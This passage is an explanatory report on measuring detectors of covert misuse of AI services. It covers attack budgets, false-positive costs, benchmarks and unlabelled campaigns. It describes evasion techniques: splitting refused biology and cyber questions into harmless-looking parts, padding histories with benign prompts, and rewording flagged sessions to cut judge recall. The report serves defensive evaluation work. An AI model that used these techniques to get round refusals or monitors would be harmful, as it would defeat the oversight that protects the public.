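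To measure that, testers have to attack the running detector, using test accounts and invented customer data. The team should state the testers' budget of attempts, accounts and days, because the result depends heavily on it. Alfano and colleagues ran two attack programs against the same model on the same 100 harmful goals. The stronger program achieved half the goals within 30 attempts per goal, while the weaker one needed 131. With 256 attempts, the stronger program achieved 84 per cent of the goals and the weaker one 54 per cent.

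Test results also depend on what the testers know. In one round, they should see only what a customer sees. In another, they can see scores and thresholds, as the red team that attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor did. This access helps them find faults faster, but it makes the detector look weaker than it would against most outsiders.

A team can also run an experiment on live traffic. *The Limits of Query Monitoring* proposes slowing a suspected group of accounts at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. Because the times are random, ordinary changes in traffic are unlikely to produce that pattern. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work. But it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82 to 98 per cent of the time, so a positive result would still need investigation.

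### A thousand wrong flags and 200 reviews

Suppose a service has a million users a day, ten of whom are attackers, and its detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest users. That produces 1,000 wrong flags a day. The analysts need ten minutes for each flag and can review 200 a day. The table compares the detector's current threshold with a stricter one, using invented catch rates.

| Daily result | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
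|---|---|---|
| Honest users wrongly flagged | 1,000 | 190 |
| Attackers flagged | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Analyst hours needed to review every flag | 168 | 33 |
| Attackers found in 200 reviews | 1.6 on average | 5 |

With the looser threshold, the analysts can review only a fifth of the flags. If they choose at random, they will usually find one or two of the eight flagged attackers. The stricter threshold lowers the detector's recall from 80 to 50 per cent but triples the number of attackers the analysts find. Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first would have much the same effect.

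The daily number doesn't show how many different people are affected over time. If the detector flags honest users at random, about 31 per cent of those who use the service every day will be flagged at least once in a year. If it flags the same 1,000 people every day, far fewer people are affected, but the service becomes nearly unusable for them. The team should also report how many different people it wrongly flags over a longer period.

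Showing that a false-positive rate is low enough takes a lot of harmless data. In Alfano and colleagues' tests, one language-model classifier flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.12 per cent of sessions. If that rate applied to a million daily users, the classifier would wrongly flag 1,200 of them, six times what the analysts can review.

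Time to detect needs similar care, because campaigns that end without a flag can drop out of the calculation. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026), which deals with online influence campaigns, estimates a survival curve, the share of campaigns still unflagged after each step. Suppose a detector flags two of ten campaigns at the first step, four more end unflagged, and it then flags two of the remaining four. The standard calculation leaves the four that ended out of the second step and gives 8/10 × 2/4, or 40 per cent still unflagged, although six of the ten escaped. The paper therefore also reports a miss rate that counts every escape.

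The last figure to report is the attacker's effort, which testers can measure by recording how many attempts and accounts they need for each success, first with the detector off and then with it on. *The Limits of Query Monitoring* also measured attackers' gains by training a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected. Campaigns that evaded every detector improved the model's mathematics at most 42 per cent as much as an easily detected campaign did. The result comes from one small model and one mathematics test, but it shows that a detector can reduce an attacker's gains even without catching the attacker.

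### The 2025 benchmark for covert misuse

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test for attacks split into harmless-looking questions. NeurIPS lists the paper under a newer title, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. The test includes only biology and cybersecurity tasks that leading models consistently refuse and weaker open models can't solve, so if an attacker with a weak model gets the right answer, the help probably came from the strong model.

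GPT-4.1 answered none of the biology questions when the attacker asked them directly. When a weaker model split each question and combined GPT-4.1's answers to the parts, accuracy rose with the number of parts. On questions that strong models answer without refusing, splitting made the results worse. The attacker's gain therefore came from avoiding refusals, not from the extra computation. The gains were smaller on the cybersecurity questions.

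The benchmark also tests whether detectors can tell parts of refused questions from parts of questions that models normally answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the safety filter Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 when it judged each part separately and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the benchmark's prompts raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89, but a real defender would rarely have examples so similar to the attacks they face.

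Another detector judged each user by giving a language model the 30 most suspicious prompts from a history of up to 400. This raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard. A simpler detector that kept the most recent prompts failed when attackers added many harmless questions, because these pushed out the harmful ones. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better, but the harmless questions still caused many more false positives.

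A score of 0.86 means that, on average, the detector ranks 14 per cent of honest users as more suspicious than an attacker. With a million honest users, 140,000 would be ahead of a typical attacker in the review queue. The benchmark's honest users and attackers ask about similar subjects, so a detector should do better on ordinary traffic. On the other hand, the benchmark assumes that each attacker keeps one account.

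### Newer benchmarks and live data

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) covers 26 types of attack spread over several sessions. Its benchmark measures false alarms separately for ordinary harmless work and for harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals. A judge that read one session at a time initially caught all 26 attacks, but its recall fell by roughly half after a language model softened the wording of the sessions the judge had flagged. A judge that read the full log also lost about half its recall, while one that read only the 50 most suspicious fragments lost less.

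The benchmark has only 14 harmless scenarios of each kind, so a detector that flagged none of the 14 could still flag 19 per cent of such scenarios in a larger sample. Azarafrooz, who works for a security company, presents the results as a guide to broad designs, not a ranking of models.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built harmful AI-agent tasks that can be split in realistic ways. Agents refused the split versions less often and completed more of them. These results measure the agents' refusals, but a team could insert tasks like these into its own logs as campaigns.

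Data from live services is scarcer. About half of Alfano and colleagues' 6,282 test conversations came from deployed systems. At the same thresholds, their monitor performed worse on these conversations than on the attacks they had generated, so a team that tests only on generated attacks should expect worse results in practice.

### Campaigns that nobody has labelled

A replay can count only the campaigns that someone has identified. Suppose attackers ran 100 campaigns against the bank last year, and the bank knows about 40 of them, mostly because its existing controls caught them. Those 40 were probably easier to catch than the other 60. If a new detector flags 36 of the 40 known campaigns, its measured recall is 90 per cent. If it flags only 12 of the 60 unknown ones, its true recall is 48 per cent.

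Missing labels can also make a detector look worse than it is, because the 12 correct flags on unknown campaigns would count as false positives. Lee (2026) simulated this problem in *Inference-Layer Security*, with investigators identifying only 10 per cent of distillation sessions, typically after about 90 days. On a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are right, Lee's detector scored 0.993 out of 1 against the true answers, but 0.313 against the incomplete and sometimes wrong labels that a safety team would have. Lee chose the delays and error rates, so the size of the gap is only illustrative. Analysts should still read a sample of apparent false positives before counting them as mistakes.

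Reading random unflagged accounts won't find many missed attackers. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, a sample of 1,000 accounts has only a 1 per cent chance of including one.

Planted campaigns work better because the team knows how many there are. Testers run them on the live service without telling the analysts. If the bank plants 20 and catches 14, measured recall is 70 per cent, though with so few campaigns the true figure could be between about 46 and 88 per cent. The result also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

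Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, estimates the number of unknown campaigns from the overlap between two sources. Suppose the detector finds 60 campaigns, customer complaints reveal 40, and 24 appear in both. The detector found 60 per cent of the campaigns in the complaints (24 of 40). If it found the same share of all campaigns, there were 100 in total.

The estimate assumes that the two sources find campaigns independently. If another 100 quiet campaigns never triggered the detector or a complaint, the true total would be 200 and the detector's recall only 30 per cent. Two detectors trained on similar examples would be a poor pair because they would tend to miss the same campaigns. Complaints are a better second source because they depend on harm to a customer rather than the wording of a request.

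Reports from police, other companies and outside researchers can reveal campaigns that triggered no alarm at the bank. They often arrive months late and tend to cover attacks that caused visible damage. When one arrives, the team should replay the campaign through the detector version that was running when it happened, and record a miss if the detector raises no flag. This is possible only if the bank still has the logs.
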